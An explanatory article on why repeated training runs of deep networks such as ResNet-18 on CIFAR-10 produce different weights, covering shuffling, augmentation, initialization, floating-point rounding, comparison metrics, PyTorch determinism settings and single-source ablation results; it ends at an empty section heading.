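# Training nondeterminism in deep networks: how shuffling and random augmentation make repeated runs produce different weights

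## Terms and measurements for comparing repeated training runs

Training nondeterminism means that running the same code twice on the same data produces neural networks with different weights. The networks usually have about the same accuracy but give different answers on some images. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) trained one image classifier five times. Each of the five networks classified about 76% of the test images correctly, but their predictions on individual images varied widely.

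This variation makes methods harder to compare. Jordan (2023) notes in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* that two runs of one method on a standard image benchmark can differ by 1.3 percentage points, while the two leading methods on that benchmark were less than one point apart for most of its history. The variation might also be useful as defensive randomness, which protects a system because an attacker cannot predict its outcome.

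### How a network learns

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. An image classifier takes an image $x$ and computes one score, called a logit, for each class. A fixed formula, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the network's prediction is the class with the highest probability.

Training usually starts from random weights and adjusts them to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on examples whose correct class $y$ is known. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 costs 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 costs 2.30. Over a training set $S$, the loss of a network $f$ with weights $w$ is the average

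$$L(w;S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\ell\big(y,f(x;w)\big).$$

The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per weight. Each slope is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose a little, so a small step against the gradient lowers the loss. Computing the gradient over the whole training set for every step would be slow. Stochastic gradient descent therefore estimates it from a mini-batch, a small random group of training examples. With a mini-batch $B_t$ of $b$ examples at step $t$, the update is

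$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta_t\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{(x,y)\in B_t}\nabla_w\,\ell\big(y,f(x;w_t)\big),$$

where the learning rate $\eta_t$ sets the length of the step. An epoch is one pass through the training set. Training programs usually put the examples in a new random order before each epoch and then cut that order into mini-batches.

The mini-batch $B_t$ is one source of randomness. Suppose a weight is 0.500 in two runs and the learning rate is 0.1. If the first run draws a mini-batch with gradient 0.2 for that weight, the weight moves to 0.480. If the second run draws one with gradient 0.3, it moves to 0.470. The runs then compute their next gradients at different weights, so even an identical second mini-batch would generally produce different second steps.

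### ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10

Much of the research on repeated runs uses small networks and small images because it repeats the same training dozens or thousands of times. The usual dataset is CIFAR-10, which contains 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). Each image belongs to exactly one of ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship or truck. The test set has 1,000 images of each class. Each of the 10,000 test images accounts for 0.01 percentage points of accuracy, which helps in judging the size of a reported difference.

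ResNet-18 is a residual network with 18 layers of weights and roughly eleven million weights. Most of its layers are convolutional, meaning they slide small filters across the image. In a residual network, a shortcut adds the input of each block of layers to the block's output, so the block only needs to supply a correction. This makes deep networks easier to train.

The network and dataset alone do not determine a model's accuracy. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) reports an average accuracy of 94.9% for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, while *Randomness in Neural Network Training* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports about 93.3%. The 1.6-point gap is far too large to be chance and comes from differences in how the two groups trained.

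### A recipe as a distribution over networks

A recipe is everything that defines a training run except its random choices: the data, the architecture, the optimizer and all the settings. For their main CIFAR-10 experiments, Summers and Dinneen trained a 14-layer relative of ResNet-18 for 500 epochs with mini-batches of 512 images. The learning rate rose to 0.40 over the first three epochs, then fell along a cosine curve. Momentum of 0.9 carried part of each step into the next, and weight decay pulled every weight slightly towards zero. They also cropped and flipped the training images at random. The recipe includes the instruction to crop and flip at random, but not the particular crops and flips. With 512 images per mini-batch, an epoch takes about 98 updates and a full run about 49,000, each using a random group of images with random alterations.

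A seed is the number that starts a pseudorandom generator and so fixes every choice drawn from it. A run is one complete training under a fixed recipe, and it amounts to evaluating a function: recipe $\mathcal{A}$ and seed $s$ go in, and final weights $w=\mathcal{A}(s)$ come out. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, write out the inside of this function as one training map $\mathcal{T}$ applied $T$ times,

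$$w_T=\mathcal{T}\big(\cdots\mathcal{T}(\mathcal{T}(w_0;\xi_1);\xi_2)\cdots;\xi_T\big),$$

where $w_0$ are the starting weights and $\xi_t$ collects everything random at step $t$. The seed does not cover quite all of it. Parallel hardware may round its sums differently from one run to the next, and Summers and Dinneen note that a user can switch this variation off, at some cost in speed, but cannot seed it. Where it stays on, it acts as a further random input beside $s$.

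If the seed is random, the recipe defines a probability distribution over networks, and each run is one independent draw from it. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, write the distribution as $\mathcal{H}_{\mathcal{A}}$ and a draw as $h\sim\mathcal{H}_{\mathcal{A}}$, where $h$ is the finished network, viewed as a rule that assigns a class to every image. Any property of a single network is then a random quantity with a mean and a spread. For example, Jordan trained a nine-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times, and 21,736 of the copies classified test image number 776 correctly. Whether a network classifies this image correctly depends on the run, and the estimated probability that the recipe produces a network that does is 36.2%.

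An attacker who knows the training recipe can draw as many networks from the distribution as their computing resources allow, but this doesn't reveal which network the defender is using.

### Spread of accuracy

With $R$ runs of one recipe whose test accuracies are $a_1,\dots,a_R$ and whose mean accuracy is $\bar a$, the standard deviation of accuracy is

$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{1}{R-1}\sum_{r=1}^{R}(a_r-\bar a)^2}.$$

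Summers and Dinneen found a spread of 0.18 percentage points in test accuracy for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, or about 18 test images. With only one pair of runs, an improvement much smaller than the spread is hard to distinguish from luck. The same problem arises with language models. In *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, Thomas (2026) found that gradient clipping, which caps the size of the gradient, lowered a language model's loss from 3.692 to 3.678, and trained seven more models to get a sense of whether gains of that size could be noise.

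Accuracy on a test set is itself only an estimate. What a user cares about is the error rate on new images from the same source. Write $\mathcal{D}$ for the population from which the test images came, and $n$ for their number. The error on the test set and the true error of a network $h$ are

$$\mathrm{err}_S(h)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf 1\{h(x_i)\neq y_i\},\qquad \mathrm{err}(h)=P_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(h(x)\neq y\big),$$

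where $S$ now stands for the test set and $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. Following Jordan, the test-set variance is the variance of $\mathrm{err}_S(h)$ between runs, and the distribution-wise variance is the variance of $\mathrm{err}(h)$ between runs. They can be very different, since a network may happen to suit these 10,000 images without being any better on the next 10,000.

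### Disagreement

Two networks can have equal accuracy and still make different mistakes. Disagreement, which much of the literature calls churn, is the share of test inputs on which they predict different classes:

$$D(h,h')=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf 1\{h(x_i)\neq h'(x_i)\}.$$

Take ten images, one from each CIFAR-10 class, and two networks with these predictions:

| True class | Network 1 | Network 2 | Same answer? |
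|---|---|---|---|
| airplane, automobile, bird, deer, dog, frog, ship | all correct | all correct | yes |
| horse | deer | deer | yes |
| cat | dog | cat | no |
| truck | truck | automobile | no |

Each network labels eight of the ten images correctly, so both have an accuracy of 80% and the difference in accuracy is zero. They disagree on two images, the cat and the truck, so disagreement is 20%. The horse does not count as a disagreement because both networks give it the same wrong label. If one of them had labeled it "dog" instead, disagreement would have been 30% and both accuracies would still have been 80%.

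Accuracy does limit how far two networks can disagree. They can differ on an image only if at least one of them is wrong, so, as Bhojanapalli and colleagues prove, disagreement is at most the sum of the two error rates. It is also at least the difference between the error rates. With errors $e$ and $e'$, therefore,

$$|e-e'|\;\le\; D\;\le\;\min(e+e',\,1).$$

In the toy case, disagreement can range from 0 to 40%, and the observed 20% is halfway. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes a normalized measure that gives this position within the range, here 0.5. It is useful for comparing training recipes of different accuracy, because two very accurate networks cannot disagree much, however differently they work. For ResNet-18, with an error of 5.1%, the maximum disagreement is about 10.2%, and Summers and Dinneen measured 4.8%.

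### Correlation of outputs

Disagreement uses only the top class. It ignores whether a network was nearly certain or nearly undecided, and *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks* (2023) makes the point that two networks with similar accuracy and low disagreement can still have very different underlying scores. Summers and Dinneen therefore also compare the logits. They string together all the logits of one network on the test set, 10,000 images times ten classes, into a list $z$ of 100,000 numbers, do the same for a second network, and compute Spearman's correlation, the ordinary correlation after each number has given way to its rank in its own list:

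$$\rho(h,h')=\mathrm{corr}\big(\mathrm{rank}(z),\,\mathrm{rank}(z')\big).$$

A value of 1 means the two lists put the scores in the same order. The reported figure is the average over all pairs of runs (4,950 for 100 runs). For ResNet-18 it was 0.808.

Output correlation and disagreement can rank networks differently. Repeated runs of the 14-layer network disagreed on 10.7% of the images, more than twice the rate for ResNet-18, yet their outputs were more strongly correlated, at 0.871. Anyone who ranks recipes by how much their runs vary therefore has to name the measure.

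Bhojanapalli and colleagues used another score-based measure, surrogate churn, to check whether networks disagree only when their top classes are nearly tied. In its basic form, the measure divides each network's class probabilities by that network's largest probability, sums the absolute differences between the two networks, halves the sum and averages over images. The differences remained substantial, so near-ties alone do not explain the disagreement.

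### Gain from averaging two networks

If two networks make different mistakes, averaging their outputs can cancel some of them. Let $a_{ij}$ be the accuracy of the averaged predictions of runs $i$ and $j$. The ensemble gain is the average improvement over the two members:

$$G=\frac{2}{R(R-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left(a_{ij}-\frac{a_i+a_j}{2}\right).$$

Identical networks give a gain of zero. In the toy case, suppose network 1 assigns the cat image 0.55 for dog and 0.45 for cat, while network 2 assigns 0.20 and 0.80. The average for cat is 0.625, so the combined prediction is correct. For the truck image, suppose network 1 assigns 0.70 to truck and network 2 assigns 0.40, with the rest on automobile in both cases. The average for truck is 0.55, which is also correct. Only the horse remains wrong, so accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, a gain of ten points. If the correct answers had been less confident,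 the gain could have been zero or negative with the same 20% disagreement. Summers and Dinneen measured a gain of 0.75 points for ResNet-18.

### Distance between weights

The most direct comparison treats each network's weights as one long vector and takes the Euclidean distance $\lVert w-w'\rVert_2$, the square root of the summed squared differences. Zhuang and colleagues first scale each vector to length one, so that networks of different sizes fit on one scale:

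$$d(w,w')=\left\lVert \frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert_2}-\frac{w'}{\lVert w'\rVert_2}\right\rVert_2 .$$

The result is 0 for vectors that point the same way, about 1.41 for vectors at right angles and 2 for opposite ones.

Two networks can be a large distance apart and still behave identically. Suppose a network has one input and two hidden neurons, each of which passes on positive values and blocks negative ones. The weights into the neurons are 1 and −1, and the weights out of them are 2 and 3. Swapping the neurons, along with their connections, changes the weight vector from (1, −1, 2, 3) to (−1, 1, 3, 2). The scaled distance between the two vectors is 0.82, but both networks compute the same output for every input. A layer with hundreds of neurons has an enormous number of such reorderings. Kwok and colleagues therefore also compare networks after searching for the reordering that best matches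 one network's neurons to the other's. The search is approximate, so some of the remaining distance may still be due to ordering.

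## How shuffling, augmentation, initialization and rounding change the weights

Initialization sets the starting weights $w_0$ once, before the first step. After that, shuffling determines which images make up each mini-batch $B_t$, augmentation determines what those images look like, and rounding slightly alters almost every sum the hardware computes. All three affect the weights through the gradient.

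### Why the order of the mini-batches matters

Suppose two runs start from the same weights $w$ and train on the same two mini-batches, but in opposite orders. The order can matter because, as *The Order Is The Message* (2026) points out, each update changes the weights at which the program computes the next gradient. If the mini-batches' gradients at $w$, $g_1$ and $g_2$, were the same at all weights, both runs would subtract $\eta(g_1+g_2)$ and the order would make no difference.

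The Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. After a step on batch 1, the gradient of batch 2 is approximately $g_2-\eta H_2g_1$. The two orders therefore end at

$$w_{12}\approx w-\eta(g_1+g_2)+\eta^2H_2g_1,\qquad w_{21}\approx w-\eta(g_1+g_2)+\eta^2H_1g_2,$$

and the difference between them is

$$w_{12}-w_{21}\approx\eta^2\,(H_2g_1-H_1g_2).$$

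In *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, Sweeney (2026) proves this formula for losses that are smooth near $w$, with an error of at most a constant times $\eta^3$. ResNet-18's loss isn't smooth everywhere. It has kinks because the network's neurons set negative values to zero. The formula still describes small steps that cross no kink.

An example with one weight shows the effect. Let the two mini-batches have losses $(w-1)^2/2$ and $(w+1)^2$, and let training start at $w=0$ with a learning rate of 0.1. The gradients are $w-1$ and $2(w+1)$, and the second derivatives are 1 and 2.

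- Batch 1 first: the gradient is −1, so the weight moves to 0.1. The gradient of batch 2 is now 2.2, and the weight ends at −0.12.
- Batch 2 first: the gradient is 2, so the weight moves to −0.2. The gradient of batch 1 is now −1.2, and the weight ends at −0.08.

The difference is −0.04, which matches $0.1^2\times(2\times(-1)-1\times 2)$. The match is exact because the losses are quadratic.

In this example the difference would not last if both runs kept alternating between the batches with suitably shrinking steps, because both would approach the combined loss's single lowest point, at $w=-1/3$. The loss of a deep network, however, has many low points, and a small difference in the weights can change which one a run reaches.

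### Momentum makes order matter more

The formula assumes plain gradient descent. With momentum of 0.9, each step uses the current gradient plus 0.9 times the direction of the previous step. In the same example, starting with no stored direction, the result is −0.03 if batch 1 comes first and −0.26 if batch 2 does. The gap between the two orders grows from 0.04 to 0.23 and changes sign. Over the two steps, the first gradient is multiplied by 1.9 in total and the second by 1, so changing the order changes how much each batch's gradient contributes.

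This difference is proportional to $\eta$, so at small learning rates it is much larger than one proportional to $\eta^2$. *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (Sweeney, 2026) derives the general result for short windows of training and checks it by replaying the same data in different orders from one saved state. The variance between orders grew as the fourth power of the learning rate for plain gradient descent and as the square for momentum. For AdamW, which keeps running averages of the gradients and their squares, the measured exponent was 1.83.

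Part of the momentum effect is temporary, because a late gradient keeps changing the weights after the window closes. At a constant learning rate, 90% of its total effect has occurred after 22 steps. In a long run, the unequal weighting therefore mostly affects the last few dozen updates, while the $\eta^2$ effect arises throughout.

### Three ways to choose the next images

*Revisiting Convergence* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes methods that go through the data in some order from methods that draw each example independently. A program can shuffle once before training and reuse that order in every epoch, or it can draw a new order for each epoch, as Summers and Dinneen did. Each of their 500-epoch runs on CIFAR-10 drew 500 orders of 50,000 images, and the number of possible orders for one epoch has more than 213,000 digits.

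With mini-batches of 512, the CIFAR-10 training set divides into 97 full batches and a short batch of 336 images. A new shuffle changes which images share a batch and the order of the batches. Unless the program drops the short batch, the shuffle also changes which 336 images count for more, since each of them contributes 1/336 of a step instead of 1/512. If a program shuffles only once, the same images share a batch in every epoch.

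Sampling with replacement draws every example independently, so in 50,000 draws some images come up several times and on average about 37% of them, or 18,400, never appear. *On the Trajectories of SGD Without Replacement* (2023) notes that the mini-batches add up to the whole dataset under both kinds of shuffling, but not under sampling with replacement. When the steps are small, two shuffled epochs of plain gradient descent therefore have nearly the same sum of gradients, and their weight updates differ mainly by terms in $\eta^2$. Two epochs sampled with replacement contain different images, so their updates already differ by a term in $\eta$.

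ResNet-18 is a partial exception because it uses batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network using their mean and spread over the current mini-batch. Each image's gradient therefore depends on the other images in its batch, so regrouping the images changes the sum of the gradients even before the weights change.

### Augmentation

The usual augmentation for CIFAR-10 pads each side of the image with 4 pixels, making it 40 by 40, and then cuts out a random 32 by 32 square. The square can start at any of $40-32+1=9$ horizontal and 9 vertical positions, which gives 81 crops. A left-right flip with probability one half doubles this to 162 versions of each image, including the original.

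Each time the program loads an image, it randomly draws one of 162 versions. Over 500 epochs the network sees each version about three times on average, but two runs see them in different orders. Even if both runs use the same 512 images in a given step, they will draw the same version of only about three of them.

A different version of an image gives a different gradient because the gradient depends on the pixels. For example, a network might take an image of two pixels and output $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, with the loss $(w_1x_1+w_2x_2-1)^2/2$. The gradient with respect to the weights is the output error times the pixel values. Here the weights are (0.5, 0.2), the image is (1, 0), and its mirror image is (0, 1).

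| Version | Output | Error | Gradient | Weights after a step of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original (1, 0) | 0.5 | −0.5 | (−0.5, 0) | (0.55, 0.20) |
| flipped (0, 1) | 0.2 | −0.8 | (0, −0.8) | (0.50, 0.28) |

Both rows use the same data order, but the weights differ after a single step. Although averaging in a real mini-batch divides each image's contribution by 512, nearly all of the images differ between runs. Fixing the shuffle therefore doesn't make two runs produce the same weights if the crops and flips can still vary.

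### Starting weights and dropout

A network cannot start with all its weights equal, because the neurons in a layer would then receive identical gradients and never become different. Programs therefore draw the weights at random, usually from a bell curve around zero whose width depends on the number of inputs to a neuron. For a layer with 3 by 3 filters and 64 input channels, each neuron has 576 inputs, and a common rule sets the standard deviation to $\sqrt{2/576}\approx0.059$. Two such draws are almost at right angles, so the runs start at a scaled distance of about 1.41. Runs that differ only in shuffling or augmentation start at a distance of zero and separate during training. *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026) avoids the random draw by computing the starting weights from a fixed formula, which gave identical bits on four models of graphics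 processor.

Dropout sets a new random selection of a layer's outputs to zero at each training step. A weight that multiplies a zeroed output gets no gradient from that example, so two runs with the same data but different selections update their weights differently. The standard ResNet-18 has no dropout, but many other networks do.

### Rounding depends on the order of addition

Even with every random draw fixed, two runs can still produce different weights. Computers usually store a number in 32 bits, enough for about seven decimal digits, and round the result of every addition to the nearest number they can store. The rounding error depends on the numbers being added, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result.

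Floating-point addition is not associative, so $(a+b)+c$ and $a+(b+c)$ can differ. Warden's *Why is it so difficult to retrain neural networks* gives an example using 0.00000005, 0.00000005 and 1. Just above 1, 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.00000012 apart. Adding 0.00000005 to 1 covers less than half of that gap, so the result rounds back to 1, and adding the second 0.00000005 has no effect either. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0000001, which is more than half of the gap, so adding this to 1 gives a total that rounds up to 1.00000012.

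Training involves very long sums of this kind. In a ResNet-18 layer that works at the full 32 by 32 resolution, the gradient of a single filter weight adds up one product for each position in each image, which makes 524,288 products for 512 images.

### Parallel sums and the choice of algorithm

Most training uses graphics processing units (GPUs), which divide a long sum among thousands of small processors. In the fastest arrangement, each processor adds its partial result to a shared total as soon as that result is ready, an operation called atomic addition. The hardware ensures that no contribution is lost, but the contributions can arrive in any order. Warden explains that the timing depends on factors such as which data are in the cache and whether another task interrupts a core.

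The alternative is to add the numbers in a fixed tree, which NVIDIA describes in *Controlling Floating-Point Determinism in NVIDIA CCCL*. Each thread first adds its own numbers, groups of threads then combine their results in a set pattern, and a second program adds the group totals. The pattern doesn't depend on which thread finishes first, so the same GPU produces the same bits every time. This is somewhat slower because the groups have to wait for each other and the GPU has to start a second program.

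The order of addition can also change when the software picks a different algorithm for a convolution, since mathematically equivalent algorithms can add in different orders. The library cuDNN, which carries out convolutions on NVIDIA's GPUs, has an option to time several algorithms at the start and keep the fastest. *Reproducibility* (2026), a page in the manual for the training framework PyTorch, warns that noise in these timings can lead to a different choice on the next run, even on the same machine.

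In one test by Summers and Dinneen, nondeterminism in cuDNN changed the output of a single operation by only 0.003%, but such a change affects the gradient, then the weights, and then every later gradient. When Bhojanapalli and colleagues fixed every random choice, their runs on CPUs produced identical predictions, while on GPUs the weights diverged within 100 steps. Morin and Willetts (2020), in *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, likewise obtained different networks from 50 GPU runs with the same seeds.

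### Settings that make a run repeat bit for bit

Bhojanapalli and colleagues called this hardware variation unavoidable in 2021. On a single machine with unchanged software, it is now usually possible to remove it. In PyTorch the necessary settings are:

| Setting | What it fixes |
|---|---|
| `torch.manual_seed(0)` | PyTorch's own draws, such as starting weights and dropout |
| `random.seed(0)` and `numpy.random.seed(0)` | augmentation code that uses Python's or NumPy's generators |
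| `generator` and `worker_init_fn` in the data loader | the shuffle, and the draws of the processes that load images |
| `torch.backends.cudnn.benchmark = False` | the choice of convolution algorithm |
| `torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True)` | the order of addition, in every operation that has a deterministic version |
| `CUBLAS_WORKSPACE_CONFIG=:4096:8` | some operations of NVIDIA's matrix library |

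The fourth setting, turning off benchmarking, makes PyTorch use the same algorithm every time, but that algorithm may itself use atomic additions. According to PyTorch's *torch.use_deterministic_algorithms*, the fifth setting switches two-dimensional convolutions, which make up most of ResNet-18, to deterministic versions. If an operation has no deterministic version, the program stops with an error. One example is the gradient of adaptive average pooling, which shrinks a grid of values to a chosen size. PyTorch can instead print a warning and continue, but then repeated runs may produce different weights.

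Making training deterministic slows it by widely varying amounts. Summers and Dinneen report a slowdown of about 15% with deterministic cuDNN. *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* reports 20–30% for PyTorch's global setting, but only about 1% for replacing the one pooling operation that caused nondeterminism in its convolutional network. Comparing a hash, a short fingerprint computed from all the trained weights, then confirmed that repeated runs matched. Warden cites an older TensorFlow training run that went from 28 to 105 minutes when made deterministic.

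These settings remove variation between runs with the same seed, but not between runs with different seeds. Anyone with the seed, the data, the code and a matching machine can repeat the run, so a defender who relies on unpredictable weights has to keep the seed secret.

### Why a new machine or library version can break the repeat

PyTorch does not guarantee the same results across releases or platforms, or between a GPU and a CPU. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes determinism, meaning the same bits on the same machine, from reproducibility, meaning the same bits on different machines. Summing numbers in a fixed tree order gives determinism, but not reproducibility if another GPU uses a tree of a different shape.

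The hardware can also round differently within a single operation. Many processors can compute $a\times b+c$ either in one instruction that rounds once or in two that round separately. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and computes $1.23\times4.56-5.60$. The exact product is 5.6088. With a single rounding at the end, the answer is 0.0088. If the computer rounds the product to 5.61 first, the answer is 0.01. Compilers choose between the two forms differently for different chips. Chips also differ in how they handle numbers extremely close to zero, which Apple's GPUs replace with zero and NVIDIA's keep by default.

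The same seed may produce different random numbers on different GPUs. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) compared five GPU models and found that PyTorch drew identical random integers on all of them for lists of up to 40,960 numbers. At 40,961, one older model deviated from the rest. Most of the convolutional layers in ResNet-18 have more weights than that, so a program that draws its starting weights on the GPU could get different weights from the same seed.

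Software updates can have a similar effect. In a 2026 forum thread, *Embedding became non-deterministic in PyTorch 2.11*, a user who had moved from version 2.8 to 2.12 found that some models no longer gave the same results across runs. The user traced this to a faster way of computing gradients for embeddings, the tables that turn words into vectors. A PyTorch developer replied that determinism is guaranteed only with the deterministic setting on, and that without it operations may gain or lose determinism between versions.

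Adding GPUs also changes the sums, because each GPU computes a part and the parts must then be combined. Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertiSum*, trained a language model on two GPUs and got the same bits when they repeated the run. On four GPUs the results changed. Before any training, the change affected 18 times as many of the model's predicted words with 4-bit numbers as with the more usual 16-bit format.

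### Identical training on different hardware

Some recent projects produce bit-identical results on different machines. Donaghy and colleagues trained Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion weights, so that outsiders can recompute any training step on their own hardware and check that the published weights came from the published data. Their software adds numbers in the same order on every machine, never merges a multiplication with an addition, and sets the tiniest numbers to zero on every chip. It computes each random number from the seed and a position, so the draws don't depend on how the hardware divides the work. The order of the training text doesn't depend on the number of GPUs either. Together, these measures made training 5.2 to 6.8 times slower than ordinary PyTorch, even though Open-1B used 8-bit arithmetic, which takes less computation than the 16-bit arithmetic in the PyTorch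 version.

Rhyner and colleagues avoid most of that overhead by making the order of addition irrelevant. Their method, CertiSum, uses a 4-bit format in which a number can only take values such as 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, times a scale that it shares with its neighbours. Products of such numbers have few digits, so their sum often fits into the 24 significant binary digits of a 32-bit number without rounding, and an unrounded sum is the same in every order. In a test on ordinary training text, 99.2% of matrix multiplication results needed no rounding. The program uses a safe upper bound to check for this as it runs, and recomputes the remaining results exactly. Over 200 training steps, an 8-billion-weight model stayed bit-for-bit identical on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs. The method added 12% to 60% to the time per step on larger inputs, and up to 77% on smaller ones.

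Repeating a run exactly adds far less overhead when the hardware stays the same. Rhyner and colleagues list an overhead of 2% for Megatron Core, a system for training large language models that guarantees bit-identical results only for the same configuration. For EasyScale, a system that lets the number of GPUs change during training, they list less than 1% on one type of GPU, but 236% for convolutional networks across different types of GPU.

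Large developers have started to make training deterministic. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes the training software of DeepSeek-V4, a large Chinese language model, as deterministic from end to end. One reason is to make debugging easier. In *OpGuard*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues compare production training runs bit by bit, because normal noise in the loss can hide a fault that corrupts a few operations. Repeatable training is still not the default, and a typical ResNet-18 run varies unless someone turns on deterministic settings.

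### Incomplete seeding

A training program often has several random generators, and a setting called "seed" may control only some of them. Liu and Wu (2026) describe such a case in *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough*, from their own work on models that combine images and text. They trained their main model three times, with seeds 1, 2 and 3, and reported the spread of the scores. The seed controlled the starting weights and dropout but not the data shuffling, so all three runs used the same examples in the same order.

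No one could have spotted this from the results, because the three runs gave different scores, as expected from three seeds, and the standard deviations of 0.001 to 0.011 looked normal. Liu and Wu disclose the problem in an appendix and give the fix, a single line that sets all the generators just before training starts. They argue that the reported spread is a lower bound on the full spread. This is true on average over the possible orders, but a particular order can have an unusually large spread, and three runs are too few to tell whether this one did.

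Data order can change the outcome of close comparisons. In *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise*, Sweeney fine-tuned a small language model on two mixtures of mathematics and code, with 25 shuffles of each. Depending on the learning rate, comparing one run of each mixture ranked them incorrectly in 17% to 44% of cases. Using the same shuffle for every run would hide this variation.

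The opposite mistake is to leave a generator unseeded and expect the run to repeat. According to PyTorch's manual, seeding NumPy's global generator does not affect code that creates its own generator. Two checks catch most of these errors. The first is that runs with the same seed end with the same hash of the weights. The second is that runs with different seeds start from different weights, load different first images and crop images differently.

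Giving each source of randomness its own generator is safer than sharing one. If the starting weights and the shuffle draw from the same stream of random numbers, adding a layer to the network uses more of the stream and so also changes the order of the data. An experiment meant to test the layer would then change two things at once. Separate generators also let an experimenter vary one source while holding the others fixed.

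## Experiments that vary one source of randomness at a time

Between 2019 and 2023, several groups varied one source of randomness at a time, mostly in residual networks trained on CIFAR-10, to measure how much each contributes to the variation between runs. Some concluded that one source dominates. In the largest experiments, however, each source alone produced about as much variation after long training as all of them together.

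### One seed per source

Summers and Dinneen label the seeds $S_1$ for initialization, $S_2$ for shuffling, and so on. To test initialization with 100 runs, they train with $S_1=1,2,\dots,100$ and hold every other seed constant, usually at 1. They keep cuDNN in deterministic mode when they vary another source. To test cuDNN itself, they fix all the seeds and turn that mode off.

They trained the 14-layer residual network, ResNet-14, 100 times under each of seven conditions:

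| What varied | Spread of accuracy (points) | Disagreement | Output correlation | Ensemble gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initialization | 0.23 | 10.7% | 0.872 | 1.82 |
| Shuffling | 0.25 | 10.6% | 0.871 | 1.81 |
| Augmentation | 0.23 | 10.7% | 0.872 | 1.83 |
| cuDNN | 0.22 | 10.5% | 0.873 | 1.76 |
| Shuffling and cuDNN | 0.21 | 10.6% | 0.871 | 1.80 |
| Shuffling, augmentation and cuDNN | 0.22 | 10.7% | 0.871 | 1.84 |
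| All sources | 0.26 | 10.7% | 0.871 | 1.82 |

The rows are almost the same. A standard deviation estimated from 100 runs has an error of about 7%, or 0.02 points here, so chance could easily explain the gap between the lowest of the seven estimates, 0.21, and the highest, 0.26. The most surprising result is that the cuDNN runs, which had identical starting weights, images and crops and differed only in rounding, disagreed on 10.5% of the test images.

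The networks' internal representations also differed by similar amounts whichever source of randomness varied. Summers and Dinneen compared 25 networks per condition using centered kernel alignment, which scores how similarly two layers respond to the same images. The conditions differed a little, mainly at the output of the first residual block, but much less than the layers differed from each other. The effects were also similar in a small recurrent language model, whose runs predicted different words 17.3% of the time when only initialization varied, 17.3% when only dropout and similar random operations varied, and 17.4% when both did.

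Each row depends on the constants chosen for the other seeds, which is a weakness of the protocol. Varying the initialization with $S_2=1$ measures the spread for only one sequence of shuffles, and the spread might be larger or smaller for another. Summers and Dinneen repeated some experiments with the constant set to 2 and 3 and reached the same general conclusions. Testing every combination of 100 values for three seeds would take a million runs.

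### What additive sources would look like

Suppose each source pushed the accuracy up or down by its own independent amount:

$$a=\mu+f_1(S_1)+f_2(S_2)+\dots+f_N(S_N),\qquad \mathrm{Var}(a)=\sum_{i=1}^N\mathrm{Var}\big(f_i(S_i)\big).$$

The variances would then add. Given the four single-source rows, the spread when everything varies should be $\sqrt{0.23^2+0.25^2+0.23^2+0.22^2}\approx0.47$ points, but Summers and Dinneen measured 0.26. Equivalently, four equal sources that together produce 0.26 would each produce 0.13. Similarly, if each source changed the logits slightly and independently, one of four equal sources would cause roughly half the disagreement that all four cause together, or about 5%.

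Two coins show how a single source can produce all of the variance. If the score is the number of heads, tossing one coin and leaving the other fixed gives a variance of 1/4, and tossing both gives 1/2. If the score is instead 1 when the coins match and 0 when they don't, the variance is 1/4 whether you toss one coin or both, because tossing either one already makes the result completely unpredictable. Long training of a deep network behaves like the second case, because changing any one seed produces what looks like a new sample from the distribution of networks that the training recipe produces. Summers and Dinneen attribute this to instability, since even the smallest possible change to one starting weight had nearly the same effect as changing a seed.

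The pattern depends on the network having hidden layers. Summers and Dinneen also trained a linear classifier, which has no hidden layers and whose loss has no separate minima for different runs to reach. Varying only its initialization gave a spread of 0.03 points and a disagreement of 0.5%, while varying everything gave 0.10 points and 5.5%. The effect of initialization mostly disappears during training, but the order and cropping of recent images still affect the final weights. Adding one fully connected hidden layer was enough to remove the difference. Disagreement was then 24.2% when only initialization varied and 24.9% when everything varied.

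Keeping one source of randomness secret could therefore be enough for a defender who wants unpredictable weights. An attacker who knows the starting weights, the crops and the exact arithmetic of a ResNet-14 run, but not the shuffle, would still get copies that disagree with the defender's network on about 10.6% of images, compared with about 10.7% for copies trained without any of this knowledge.

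### Jordan's replication

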